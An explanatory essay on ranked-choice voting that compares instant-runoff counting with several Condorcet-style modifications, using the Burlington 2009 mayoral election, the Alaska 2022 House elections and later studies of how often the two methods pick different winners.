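C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by 41 to 40. If unranked candidates get no points, the scores are A 91, B 89 and C 82, so C is eliminated and A wins. If unranked candidates get half a point each, the scores are A 100.5, B 98.5 and C 101, so B is eliminated and C then beats A.

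The proof still holds with half points because they split each missing preference equally between the two candidates. Every contest still has a total of V votes, and its winner still has more than V/2. Baldwin's rules credit half a preference to each candidate for this reason. The proof fails with zero points because the contests no longer have equal totals. Giving each candidate one point happens to save C in this example but can fail with other ballots.

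The version of the Borda count used can change who wins a real election. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025), two of five versions of the plain Borda count failed to elect McCarthy, the Condorcet winner in Pierce County. In Minneapolis, the winner under Borda elimination depends on how many points unranked candidates get. If they get none, Worlobah is last after Anderson and Gaskin are eliminated, with 7,691 points to Gordon's 7,807 and Arab's 8,361. Worlobah is then eliminated, and Arab beats Gordon. If unranked candidates get half points, Gordon is last instead, and Worlobah beats Arab.

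If a law called for elimination by "total votes" without specifying how to count partial ballots, whoever wrote the software would have to decide. A law meant to protect the Condorcet winner should specify half points.

### A contest between the bottom two

Another modification stays closer to IRV. Officials find the two candidates with the fewest votes in the current IRV count, compare them head to head on all the ballots, and eliminate the loser.

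In the 100-ballot election, the bottom two are B with 35 votes and C with 25. C beats B head to head by 65 to 35, so B is eliminated. B's ballots move to C, who beats A by 60 to 40.

The method never eliminates a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner who lands in the bottom two beats the other candidate there. Partial ballots cause no difficulty, because a ballot that ranks neither of the two candidates doesn't count in their contest. The method is easy to explain to someone who already understands IRV, and it gives A's 40 supporters a say between B and C.

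The bottom-two count is less attractive in a three-way cycle, where it always elects whoever leads in current votes when three candidates are left. Call the leader L, and suppose L beats M, M beats N and N beats L. L sits out the first contest, in which M eliminates N, the only candidate who could have beaten L. L then beats M. In Minneapolis, Arab was ahead when three candidates were left. Gordon and Worlobah were the bottom two, Gordon won their contest by 73 votes, and Arab would then have beaten Gordon.

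With three candidates and no ties, this method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the first-preference leader if there isn't. That might appeal more to defenders of plurality than to supporters of IRV.

### Checking for a Condorcet winner before each elimination

The most direct modification is for officials to check the pairwise table before each elimination. If one candidate beats every other remaining candidate, that candidate wins immediately. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest current votes, as in IRV, and check again.

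In the 100-ballot election, officials identify C as the Condorcet winner before eliminating any candidate, and the count ends. This method always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, because officials check for one before they eliminate anyone.

Darlington describes a similar method, Condorcet-Hare, that checks only once and uses the ordinary IRV winner if the check finds nobody. The voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman judged it the best method in 2019, Darlington reports, with minimax and IRV close behind. With three candidates it makes no difference whether officials check once or repeatedly, because a single elimination leaves two. With four it can:

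| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | D > A > B > C |
| 20 | D > C > A > B |
| 32 | B > C > A > D |
| 15 | A > B > C > D |
| 13 | C > A > B > D |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the first check finds no Condorcet winner. C has the fewest votes and is eliminated. A now beats both remaining rivals, B by 68 to 32 and D by 60 to 40, so a second check elects A. With only the first check, IRV eliminates A next, with 28 votes, and B wins even though 68 voters prefer A to B. Repeating the check takes little extra work once officials have the pairwise table.

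Repeated checking, the bottom-two count and Borda elimination with half points also always elect a member of Nanson's smallest group. Each removes one candidate at a time. If only one member of the group is left, that candidate beats everyone else still in the race, and none of these counts can remove a candidate who does.

When there is a Condorcet winner, then, all of these methods elect the same person. In Minneapolis they don't:

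| Method | Minneapolis winner |
|---|---|
| IRV | Worlobah |
| Minimax, by margins | Arab |
| Minimax, by votes against | Worlobah |
| Borda elimination, half points | Worlobah |
| Borda elimination, zero points | Arab |
| Bottom-two contest | Arab |
| Repeated Condorcet check | Worlobah |

Gordon wins under none of them. The ballots give little basis for choosing confidently between Arab and Worlobah, and a fair-minded person could accept either. For a state that already uses IRV, the repeated check seems the easiest change to defend. It departs from IRV only when a candidate beats every remaining rival, and it avoids the problem with Borda points on partial ballots. Like every method that meets the Condorcet criterion, it fails later-no-harm.

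### Use and proposals

Condorcet methods have been used far more in private elections than in public ones. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website that the computer scientist Andrew Myers created in 2003, had run more than 13,000 elections and polls by the time Darlington wrote. In 2017 Myers changed its default method from Schulze to minimax, citing an earlier version of Darlington's paper as the main reason.

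Completion rules matter more in the site's polls than in public elections. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 74 percent of the 22,309 usable polls. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, and ties and cycles are much more likely with so few voters than with thousands.

Marquette, Michigan, reportedly used Nanson's method in the 1920s. But according to McCune and Wilson (2026), IRV is now the only ranked method used to fill a single office in American political elections.

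Vermont legislators have heard the case for electing the Condorcet winner. Maskin testified to a House committee there, and the slides on Burlington were testimony on H.424, a 2023 bill. Alaska, the subject of Maskin and Foley's column, has not adopted Total Vote Runoff. In November 2026 its officials still eliminated the candidate with the fewest current votes, and its voters were asked whether to keep ranked ballots at all.

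## Burlington 2009 and Alaska 2022: Condorcet winners eliminated

Burlington, Vermont, held an IRV election for mayor on 3 March 2009, and Alaska held one for a vacant seat in the US House on 16 August 2022. Each had a Condorcet winner who was eliminated in third place. These elections are the two Condorcet failures in Graham-Squire and McCune's data. The ballots from both are public, so anyone can recount them by another method.

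### Burlington's ballots

Bob Kiss, the mayor, belonged to Vermont's Progressive Party, which is to the left of the Democrats. His main opponents were the Republican Kurt Wright, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the independent Dan Smith. James Simpson ran for the Greens. The rounds below come from *Burlington 2009 Mayoral Election*, a page on RCVis, a site that displays ranked-choice results.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
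|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Kiss | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Montroll | 2,063 | 2,554 | out |
| Smith | 1,306 | out | |
| Simpson and write-ins | 71 | out | |
| Exhausted so far | 0 | 147 | 602 |

Officials eliminated Smith, Simpson and the write-ins together. This passes Morton's test, because their combined 1,377 votes were fewer than the 2,063 for Montroll, the next candidate up. Montroll gained the most from these transfers but was still 427 votes behind Kiss and was eliminated next. Transfers from Montroll's ballots then put Kiss ahead of Wright, who had led both earlier rounds, and Kiss won with 51.5 percent of the continuing ballots.

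The count never used the second choices of Kiss's or Wright's supporters. Graham-Squire and McCune give the full rankings as they stood with three candidates left. Each row below shows where one candidate's ballots would have gone next.

| Counting for | Montroll next | Kiss next | Wright next | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Kiss | 2,043 | – | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
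| Wright | 1,513 | 495 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. Montroll's total is his own 2,554 ballots plus the 1,513 Wright ballots that ranked him next. Kiss's is his own 2,982 plus the 495 Wright ballots that ranked him next. The same method gives the totals for the other head-to-head contests.

| | above Montroll | above Kiss | above Wright |
|---|---|---|---|
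| **Montroll** | – | 4,067 | 4,597 |
| **Kiss** | 3,477 | – | 4,314 |
| **Wright** | 3,668 | 4,064 | – |

*The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) reports that Montroll beat both rivals and also beat Smith by 4,570 to 2,997. Montroll was therefore the Condorcet winner.

The ballot table has four more ballots than the official second round, so Kiss beats Wright by 4,314 to 4,064 in the table and by 4,313 to 4,061 in the official count. Bristow-Johnson's counts from the city clerk's files match the official totals and put Montroll ahead of Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476. The differences are far too small to change the result of any contest.

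In Burlington, as in the 100-ballot election, the plurality, ranked-choice and Condorcet winners were three different candidates. Wright corresponds to A, who led on first preferences but lost head-to-head to both of the others. Kiss, the ranked-choice winner, corresponds to B, and Montroll, the Condorcet winner, to C. The vote shares were also similar, with 37, 34 and 29 percent of the ballots for Wright, Kiss and Montroll when three candidates remained, compared with 40, 35 and 25 percent for A, B and C.

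### Alaska's ballots

Alaska first used IRV in the 2022 special election to replace Don Young, a Republican U.S. representative who had died in March. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. A fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, withdrew before the vote.

RCVis' *Alaska House of Representatives Special Election* gives the official rounds:

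| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 74,817 | 75,799 | 91,266 |
| Palin | 58,339 | 58,973 | 86,026 |
| Begich | 52,536 | 53,810 | out |
| Write-ins | 2,974 | out | |
| Inactive so far | 0 | 84 | 11,374 |

When Begich was eliminated, 27,053 ballots went to Palin, 15,467 to Peltola and 11,290 to neither. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022* divides the last group into 11,243 exhausted ballots and 47 on which the voter gave two candidates the same ranking. Peltola won with 51.5 percent of the continuing ballots and became the first Democrat in nearly 15 years to win a statewide election in Alaska, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) notes.

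Identifying the Condorcet winner requires the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's supporters, which these official figures leave out. The Alaska Division of Elections published those choices in the cast vote record, a file of the rankings on every scanned ballot, with its *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022). The table below uses the tabulation in Clelland's *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023).

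| Counting for | Begich next | Palin next | Peltola next | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich's 53,810 ballots and the 34,049 of Palin's that ranked Begich next make 87,859. Peltola's 75,799 and 3,652 from Palin make 79,451.

| | above Begich | above Peltola | above Palin |
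|---|---|---|---|
| **Begich** | – | 87,859 | 101,217 |
| **Peltola** | 79,451 | – | 91,266 |
| **Palin** | 63,618 | 86,026 | – |

Begich was the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser.

Graham-Squire and McCune print a different result for the contest between Begich and Peltola, 93,052 to 79,558. Those numbers add up to 172,610, but only 167,346 of the ballots in their data rank either candidate. For Begich's total, they seem to have added the 34,078 ballots that, in their data, rank Palin first and Begich second to Palin's 58,974 first preferences instead of Begich's 53,810. The correct sum is 87,888. Peltola's total should be 79,458, from 75,799 first preferences and 3,659 of Palin's ballots.

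The corrected figures are within 30 ballots of Clelland's. Small differences remain because the state's published rules are somewhat unclear about how to treat certain ballots. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, an earlier paper by Graham-Squire and McCune, matches Clelland's figures exactly.

### Squeezed from both sides

With three candidates left, Montroll had 28.9 percent of the continuing ballots in Burlington, and Begich had 28.5 percent in Alaska. Both shares were under a third, which is necessary for IRV to eliminate a Condorcet winner. Montroll trailed Kiss by 4.8 percentage points, and Begich trailed Palin by 2.7.

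Theorists call this a centre squeeze. A candidate in the middle is the second choice of many voters on both sides, but rivals on either side take most of the first preferences. The second choices in both elections fit this pattern. In Burlington, 85 percent of Kiss's ballots that ranked another of the last three candidates put Montroll next, as did 75 percent of Wright's. In Alaska, 90 percent of such ballots for Palin and 91 percent for Peltola put Begich next.

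In Burlington, 69 percent of ballots ranked Montroll first or second, and 54 percent ranked Kiss first or second. In Alaska, the figures were 72 percent for Begich and 50 percent for Peltola. But these second choices could help Montroll and Begich only after the candidates ranked above them were eliminated, and both men were eliminated before those candidates. In Alaska, 81,456 ballots ranked Begich second, many more than ranked him first, and officials never used those second choices.

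Party labels are a less complete explanation, at least in Alaska. The two Republicans had 60 percent of the ballots between them at the three-way stage, yet the Democrat, Peltola, won. Of the 112,783 voters who preferred a Republican, only 54 percent ranked the other Republican next, 17 percent ranked Peltola next, and the rest ranked neither. Republican vote splitting, which IRV is supposed to prevent, therefore does not seem to fully explain the result.

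IRV's mutual majority guarantee didn't apply in Alaska because it required more than half of the voters to rank both Republicans above Peltola, and only 32 percent did. In Burlington, 38 percent ranked both Kiss and Montroll above Wright. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* describes an Alaskan electorate in which a majority seemingly wanted a Republican and a majority did not want Palin. Begich was the only candidate who satisfied both groups.

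### No majority of everyone who voted

Each of these elections produced two competing majorities, one for the IRV winner in the final round and one that preferred the Condorcet winner to the IRV winner. The table shows each as a share of all ballots counted in the first round.

| Contest | Winner's votes | Share of first-round ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Kiss over Wright (final round) | 4,314 | 48.1% |
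| Montroll over Kiss | 4,067 | 45.3% |
| Montroll over Wright | 4,597 | 51.2% |
| Peltola over Palin (final round) | 91,266 | 48.4% |
| Begich over Peltola | 87,859 | 46.6% |
| Begich over Palin | 101,217 | 53.6% |

Neither IRV winner had a majority of everyone who voted, and the Condorcet winners beat them head-to-head with even smaller shares. The only full majorities in the table are Montroll's over Wright and Begich's over Palin.

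Bristow-Johnson, who thinks Montroll should have been mayor, argues that a candidate doesn't need a full majority to win. If 45 people vote for one candidate, 40 for another and 15 express no preference, everyone accepts that the first has won. That standard is reasonable, but Kiss's victory over Wright also meets it. A critic who calls Kiss's majority false because of exhausted ballots should say the same of Montroll's.

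The missing preferences could have changed the head-to-head results only if the voters who omitted them differed greatly from those who stated them. In Burlington, 1,289 of Wright's ballots ranked neither Montroll nor Kiss. Kiss would have needed 940 of them, or 73 percent, to overtake Montroll, but Wright's supporters who did rank one of the two preferred Montroll by three to one. In Alaska, Peltola would have needed 70 percent of the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin to overtake Begich, but Palin's supporters who stated a preference chose Begich by nine to one.

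### Plurality's defenders and the two results

Wright would have become mayor of Burlington in 2009 if only first preferences had counted. Anthony Gierzynski, a University of Vermont political scientist who defends ordinary single-choice voting, wrote about the election in *Instant Runoff Voting*, an assessment for the Vermont Legislative Research Shop. He thinks that Progressives and Democrats want mostly the same things and should have settled their differences and united behind one candidate before the election, which IRV let them avoid doing.

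Gierzynski also criticizes IRV because Kiss would have lost to Montroll head-to-head. But Wright, whom plurality would have elected, would have lost to Montroll by more and to Kiss as well, so this evidence is even worse for plurality. Gierzynski co-signed an analysis that, according to Bouricius (2009) in *Response to Faulty Analysis of Burlington IRV Election*, acknowledged that IRV seemed to have performed better than plurality.

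In Alaska, plurality and IRV choose the same winner. Peltola had the most votes in every round, so the complaint that the first-preference leader can lose under IRV doesn't apply. Opponents of the system attacked the result anyway. Palin called the method "crazy", and Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, called it "a scam to rig elections".

A return to party primaries might not have helped the Republicans either. Palin had about 5,000 more votes than Begich. If the same people had chosen a single Republican nominee, they might well have picked Palin, who lost to Peltola head to head. This is only a rough guide, since a primary would have drawn different voters.

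### IRV's defenders

Two weeks after the Burlington election, Terry Bouricius wrote for FairVote that it was a great success. Voters had four serious candidates to choose from, nearly all the ballots were valid, and IRV kept out Wright, whom a majority did not want. Bouricius accepted that Montroll was the Condorcet winner and that Condorcet supporters could legitimately object. But Montroll would have come third under plurality and would also have missed a two-candidate runoff. Bouricius considered later-no-harm and the mutual majority property far more important than the Condorcet criterion.

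(Neither Bouricius nor Gierzynski was a neutral observer. Bouricius had held office as a Progressive, the party of Kiss, and Gierzynski had run against Kiss for the state legislature in 2002.)

The comparison with plurality and runoffs is correct and rebuts the case for returning to those methods, but not the case for counting the same ranked ballots differently. The mutual majority property doesn't rebut that case either, because no majority in Burlington ranked the same two candidates on top. Later-no-harm is the relevant part of the defence, because it meant that Wright's supporters could rank Montroll second without any risk to Wright. A Condorcet rule cannot guarantee this in every election.

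Hyman and colleagues' argument from freedom of association leads to different conclusions in the two elections. They would leave Wright's voters out of the contest between Kiss and Montroll because Montroll was eliminated before Wright. Kiss then wins by 2,982 to 2,554. If Progressives and Democrats share most of their aims, as Gierzynski says, this contest is something like a primary on the left, and there is at least a case for excluding Republicans.

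In Alaska, the same rule leaves Palin's voters out of the contest between Begich and Peltola, and Peltola wins by 75,799 to 53,810. But here the excluded voters are mostly Republicans, and the choice is between another Republican and a Democrat, so the comparison with a party primary doesn't fit. This makes the argument much weaker for Peltola than for Kiss.

### The Condorcet reading

Bristow-Johnson calls the Burlington result a failure of democracy. More voters preferred Montroll to Kiss than the reverse, so he argues that electing Kiss made the smaller group's votes count for more. Taken literally, that is an overstatement, because every ballot counted once in each round, as the judge in the Maine case said about the same kind of complaint.

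Bristow-Johnson's account of Wright's supporters is more persuasive. About 1,500 of them, a sixth of the electorate, ranked Montroll second and Kiss below that or not at all. Campaigners for IRV had told voters they could support their favourite without helping the candidate they liked least. Wright's supporters did so, but he lost and officials never counted their second choices. Clelland makes the same point about Palin's supporters in Alaska.

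Bristow-Johnson proposes a head-to-head contest between the bottom two candidates, which would have needed only one extra comparison in each election. Montroll would have beaten Kiss in Burlington's bottom-two contest, and Begich would have beaten Palin in Alaska's by 37,599 votes. Montroll and Begich would then have won their final rounds.

Supporters of IRV can still question how much voters wanted Montroll or Begich, since ranked ballots don't record this. Clelland explored the question for Alaska by modelling approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. If voters who ranked a second choice were equally likely to approve that candidate whatever their ranking, Begich would overtake Peltola once a little over a third of them did so.

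Clelland thinks Peltola would probably have won under approval voting, because voters usually approved only a few candidates in the approval elections Clelland looked at in Fargo and St. Louis. But Clelland finds that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates from zero to five and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff. Both results come from the same ballots and depend on how much weight a second choice gets, which is also what defenders of IRV and defenders of the Condorcet winner disagree about.

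Kiss's win is harder to defend than Peltola's. Peltola at least led on first preferences, whereas Kiss trailed Wright on first preferences and Montroll head to head, so his claim depends entirely on surviving the eliminations. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* concludes that two candidates can both have a strong case in a close election, which seems right for Alaska but less so for Burlington. It also predicts that Peltola's supporters would have protested if Begich had won.

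### The November 2022 rerun

Peltola had won only the rest of Young's term, so the seat was up again in November 2022. The same three candidates ran, along with Chris Bye, a Libertarian. The Alaska Division of Elections' *RCV Detailed Report* (2022) gives the official round-by-round results.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 128,755 | 129,786 | 137,263 |
| Palin | 68,330 | 69,399 | 112,471 |
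| Begich | 62,505 | 64,499 | out |
| Bye | 4,999 | out | |

Begich again went out just before Palin, and Peltola again beat Palin. But the pairwise results, worked out from Clelland's table of the November ballots, were different:

| | above Begich | above Peltola | above Palin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Begich** | – | 107,440 | 119,512 |
| **Peltola** | 133,493 | – | 137,263 |
| **Palin** | 77,823 | 112,471 | – |

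In November, Peltola was the Condorcet winner. Begich had led Peltola head-to-head by 8,408 votes in August but now trailed by 26,053. Peltola also led on first preferences and survived the eliminations. Peltola's totals against Palin and Begich were majorities of all first-round ballots, at 51.9 and 50.5 percent respectively.

About 40 percent more people voted in November than in August. Graham-Squire and McCune think the higher turnout was the most likely reason for Peltola's gains. Voters also became more partisan. Palin's share of the Begich ballots that went to a finalist rose from 64 to 85 percent. The share of Peltola's supporters who ranked nobody else rose from 31 to 51 percent.

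The November result does not justify the August one, because a different electorate voted, Peltola was by then in office, and the August ballots still show that more voters preferred Begich to her. But November is a reason not to read too much into Begich's August pairwise win of 52.5 percent to 47.5, which had disappeared within three months. Voters also formed their August preferences during a three-way campaign. If only Begich and Peltola had run, both would have campaigned differently, and some of Palin's supporters might have stayed at home.

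Begich beat Peltola in their next contest, in 2024, by 51.3 percent to 48.7, according to the Juneau Empire's *Ranked choice voting repeal fails by 0.2%*. In November 2026 Begich kept the House seat and Peltola won a seat in the Senate.

### Repeal and return in Burlington

Burlington's voters repealed IRV in March 2010, by 3,972 votes to 3,669. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* attributes this to the controversy over the 2009 result. That was one reason, and some opponents complained that the method had eliminated the most popular moderate. But Mayor Kiss had also become unpopular over the finances of city-owned Burlington Telecom, and a local columnist saw the vote as a referendum on him. The people who collected signatures for the repeal said it was about IRV itself.

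The repeal won a majority in only two of the city's seven wards, both Wright strongholds. This suggests that the anger came mainly from supporters of Wright, the first-preference leader. But many of them ranked Montroll second, so ward totals can't show whether they minded Wright's loss or Montroll's more.

Burlington's return to its old voting rule would not have helped Montroll. Under that rule, a candidate needs 40 percent of the vote to win outright, and otherwise the top two meet in a runoff. Wright led with 33 percent in 2009, so he and Kiss would have gone to a runoff. If the same people had voted the same way, Kiss would have won again.

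Burlington voters restored IRV for city council elections in 2021, by 64 percent to 36, and extended it to the mayor's office in 2023. Emma Mulvaney-Stanak, a Progressive, won the first mayoral election under the restored system in March 2024 with 51.4 percent of first preferences. She would have won under all three views because she had a majority.

### Alaska's votes on repeal

Alaskans had adopted IRV in 2020 together with an open primary, in which all the candidates appear on one ballot and the top four go on to the general election. In 2024 they voted to keep both by a margin of 743 votes, with 160,973 against repeal and 160,230 in favour, according to *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (Office of the Lieutenant Governor of Alaska, 2024). The state Republican Party had asked for the recount, which confirmed the result.

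A second repeal attempt failed more clearly in November 2026, by 54 percent to 46. Huang notes that this was the largest margin in the three votes on the system, including its adoption, and that the "no" side did better than any statewide candidate that year. Lopez (2026), in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*, also reported the repeal's defeat.

The repeal campaign made much the same case as plurality's defenders elsewhere. Repeal Now's campaign leaflet, *2026 Ballot Initiative Repeal of Ranked Choice Voting*, appeals to "one person, one vote" and warns voters about exhausted ballots. It says that 8,253 ballots "were thrown out", the number that left the count in Maine's Second District in 2018.

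These votes are weak evidence of whether Alaskans thought Begich should have won in August 2022. The 2026 measure would have restored party primaries and single-choice general elections, and would also have repealed rules on disclosing political donations, as Percival explains. People could have voted on it because of the primaries or the disclosure rules alone. The choice was also only between IRV and plurality, which both elect Peltola on the August ballots. People who objected to the August result because Begich was the Condorcet winner could not vote to keep ranked ballots and count them by pairwise contests.

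### Hunters Hill and Moab

McCune and Wilson report two more elections from 2021 in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, and they interpret both as centre squeezes. One was the mayoral race in Hunters Hill, New South Wales, Australia. The IRV winner had the lowest Borda score of the last three candidates if each unranked candidate gets one point, but not if each gets half a point or none.

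The other was a city council election in Moab, Utah. Of the last three candidates, the IRV winner had the fewest first- and second-place rankings combined. This makes the failure more striking than those in Burlington and Alaska, where Wright and Palin, rather than the winners, came last on that measure. But Moab's voters were filling more than one seat, so the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner could both serve on the council, whereas Burlington could elect only one of Kiss and Montroll.

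## How often the two winners differ, and in which electorates

Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska each stood politically between two rivals who had more first preferences. A simple model shows how a Condorcet winner in that position can lose an IRV election. Its voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, so a voter at 0.30 has 30 percent of the electorate to their left. Three candidates stand at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.72, and each voter ranks them from nearest to farthest.

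The left candidate gets the first preferences of everyone below 0.40, the halfway point between 0.30 and 0.50. The middle candidate gets everyone from 0.40 to 0.61, and the right candidate gets the rest.

| | Left (0.30) | Middle (0.50) | Right (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Final round under IRV | 51% | out | 49% |
| Head to head against the middle candidate | 40% | – | 39% |

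In the simplest form of the centre squeeze, IRV eliminates the middle candidate and the left candidate wins narrowly. But the middle candidate would beat the left one by 60 to 40, because the right candidate's supporters all prefer the middle to the left. The middle candidate would also beat the right one by 61 to 39, because the left candidate's supporters all prefer the middle to the right.

### When the middle candidate goes out

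Call the three positions l, m and r, from left to right. With evenly spread voters, the first preferences are:

- left: (l + m)/2
- middle: (r − l)/2
- right: 1 − (m + r)/2

The middle candidate's share of the vote is half the distance between the two rivals, so it does not depend on the candidate's own position, m. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 would gain voters on the right and lose as many on the left, leaving the share at 21 percent.

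The formula also implies that, when voters are evenly spread, the rivals who can squeeze out a centrist are fairly moderate. A candidate who finishes last of three has less than a third of first preferences, so the centrist can finish last only if the two rivals are less than two-thirds of the line apart. In the example they are 0.42 apart. If they stood at 0.10 and 0.92 instead, the centrist would have 41 percent of first preferences and win easily.

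By contrast, a polarized electorate has few voters near the centre. Suppose 45 percent of voters are spread between 0 and 0.3, 10 percent between 0.3 and 0.7, and 45 percent between 0.7 and 1. With rivals at 0.10 and 0.92, a candidate at 0.50 now gets only 11.5 percent of first preferences, while the left candidate gets 45 percent and the right candidate 43.5 percent. IRV eliminates the centrist, who would have beaten either rival head-to-head with at least 55 percent of the vote.

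In a three-candidate election on a line with complete rankings, IRV misses the Condorcet winner exactly when nobody has a majority of first preferences and the middle candidate has the fewest. This holds however the voters are distributed. The middle candidate beats the left one unless the left one has a majority of first preferences, since everyone else ranks the middle above the left, and the same reasoning applies to the right.

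### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

This argument works whenever voters' preferences are single-peaked, even if voters don't measure distances. Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the candidates in a single order from left to right so that every voter likes candidates less the farther they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. With A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right, no voter ranks B last, which rules out the rankings A > C > B and C > A > B.

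The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences always produce a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd and they all rank every candidate. If voters are lined up by the position of their favourite candidate, the median voter has as many voters on the left as on the right. The Condorcet winner is that voter's favourite, M. Against any candidate to the right of M, M has the support of the median voter and everyone to the median voter's left, which is more than half the electorate. The same argument works for candidates to the left of M. M therefore beats every other candidate, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

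Single-peaked preferences also limit how bad an IRV result can be. McCune and Wilson prove that, with three candidates and complete, single-peaked rankings, the IRV winner never has the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so the other two share all the last places, and a majority of voters rank whichever has more last. That candidate is the Condorcet loser, whom IRV never elects. When IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner in such an election, it therefore elects the candidate who comes second in pairwise contests.

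Real ballots fit a line only roughly. One way to check is to find the candidate whom the fewest voters ranked last and treat that candidate as the middle one. The ballot counts in Graham-Squire and McCune give these results for voters who ranked at least two of the last three candidates:

| Election | Candidate least often ranked last | Share who ranked that candidate last |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich | 6% |
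| Burlington, 2009 | Montroll | 13% |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | 28% |

The share would be zero if preferences were perfectly single-peaked, and about a third if voters filled in their ballots at random. Preferences in the two elections where the Condorcet winner was squeezed out were much closer to single-peaked than those in the Minneapolis election, which had a cycle.

### Two failures in 181 American elections

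Graham-Squire and McCune provide the best count of Condorcet failures in American public elections. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 181 elections in their data that had one, or 1.1 percent. They left out at least 100 elections with a majority winner, which cannot be Condorcet failures. Including those would lower the rate to about 0.7 percent.

Two failures in 181 elections give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the elections were independent draws from some larger population, that count would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 percent. Earlier studies add little because they covered mostly the same elections. One looked at 147 of the 182 and another looked at 35, and both found only the Burlington failure.

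The sample is also lopsided. New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland held 120 of the 182 elections, and none of these was a Condorcet failure. New York's were party primaries, and many of the 120 probably had no candidate positioned between a left-wing and a right-wing party. Alaska's elections did have such a candidate, and one of its 13 was a failure, as was one of Burlington's two. This is too little evidence to estimate a rate for partisan general elections, but it suggests that the rate is higher than the overall 1.1 percent.

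The same case can look common or rare depending on how many elections are counted. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) studied Alaska's 2022 ballots as part of a critique of IRV. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024), it found that in one race out of three the winner was not the most representative candidate. That race was presumably the August House election, which Graham-Squire and McCune count as one of 13 elections in Alaska and one of 181 nationally.

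### Larger collections that count other things

Several papers from 2026 use larger collections of ranked ballots, but none was designed to count Condorcet failures in all of its elections, so their totals can't be added to the two failures in 181 elections.

| Source and place | Elections included | What they count | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and Volić, US | 510 public elections and 28 at the American Psychological Association | No Condorcet winner | 2 of 538 |
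| Todd and Volić, Australia | 328 mayoral and state legislative elections | No Condorcet winner | 0 of 328 |
| Todd and Volić, Scotland | 1,070 council elections, mostly for several seats | No Condorcet winner | 14 of 1,070 |
| McCune and Wilson, US | 401 with at least three official candidates | IRV winner has the weakest first and second places combined | 2 of 401 |
| McCune and Wilson, Australia | 325 from almost the same collection | The same | 0 of 325 |
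| McCune and Wilson, Scotland | 1,128 council elections, cut to one candidate per party | The same | 16 of 1,128 |

Todd and Volić discuss two Condorcet failures in their American set, again Burlington and Alaska. If there are no others, the failure rate is 0.4 percent of the 536 elections with a Condorcet winner. This is lower than Graham-Squire and McCune's figure mainly because Todd and Volić's collection is larger and apparently includes races won outright on first preferences.

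The zero for Australia in McCune and Wilson's row counts only elections whose IRV winner was the weakest candidate by that row's measure. It therefore leaves out Hunters Hill, which is in their Australian set and where IRV missed the Condorcet winner. Nicholas Stephanopoulos, the law professor who assembled the Australian ballots, set out to learn how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner. He described his dataset on Election Law Blog as about 200 foreign elections, so it has evidently grown since.

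McCune and Wilson's method would also miss some failures. Only 139 of their 726 American and Australian elections had exactly three candidates. For the others, they run the IRV count until three remain and analyse only those. If IRV had already eliminated the Condorcet winner in fourth place, it could still elect the Condorcet winner among the last three, and the election would look like a success.

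The Scottish elections are the least useful for judging IRV because voters weren't choosing a single winner. They were mostly filling three or four seats, and parties often ran several candidates. The ballots are still good for testing what a method would do with a given set of rankings.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* compared many voting methods across about 4,000 ranked elections, roughly half of them political, and concluded that IRV and Condorcet methods performed best.

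### What random models predict

Theorists also estimate failure rates by generating elections at random. McCune and Wilson use two standard models that don't place voters on a left-right line. Under the impartial culture model, each voter independently picks one of the six rankings of three candidates, all equally likely. Under the impartial anonymous culture model, every possible set of totals for the six rankings is equally likely. This second model produces many lopsided elections, and a candidate has a majority of first preferences in 9/16 of all the elections it generates.

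A third model spreads voters evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and places three candidates on it at random. The failure rate is exactly 7/36. In half of these elections a candidate has a majority of first preferences, which rules out a failure, so the rate among the other half is twice as high.

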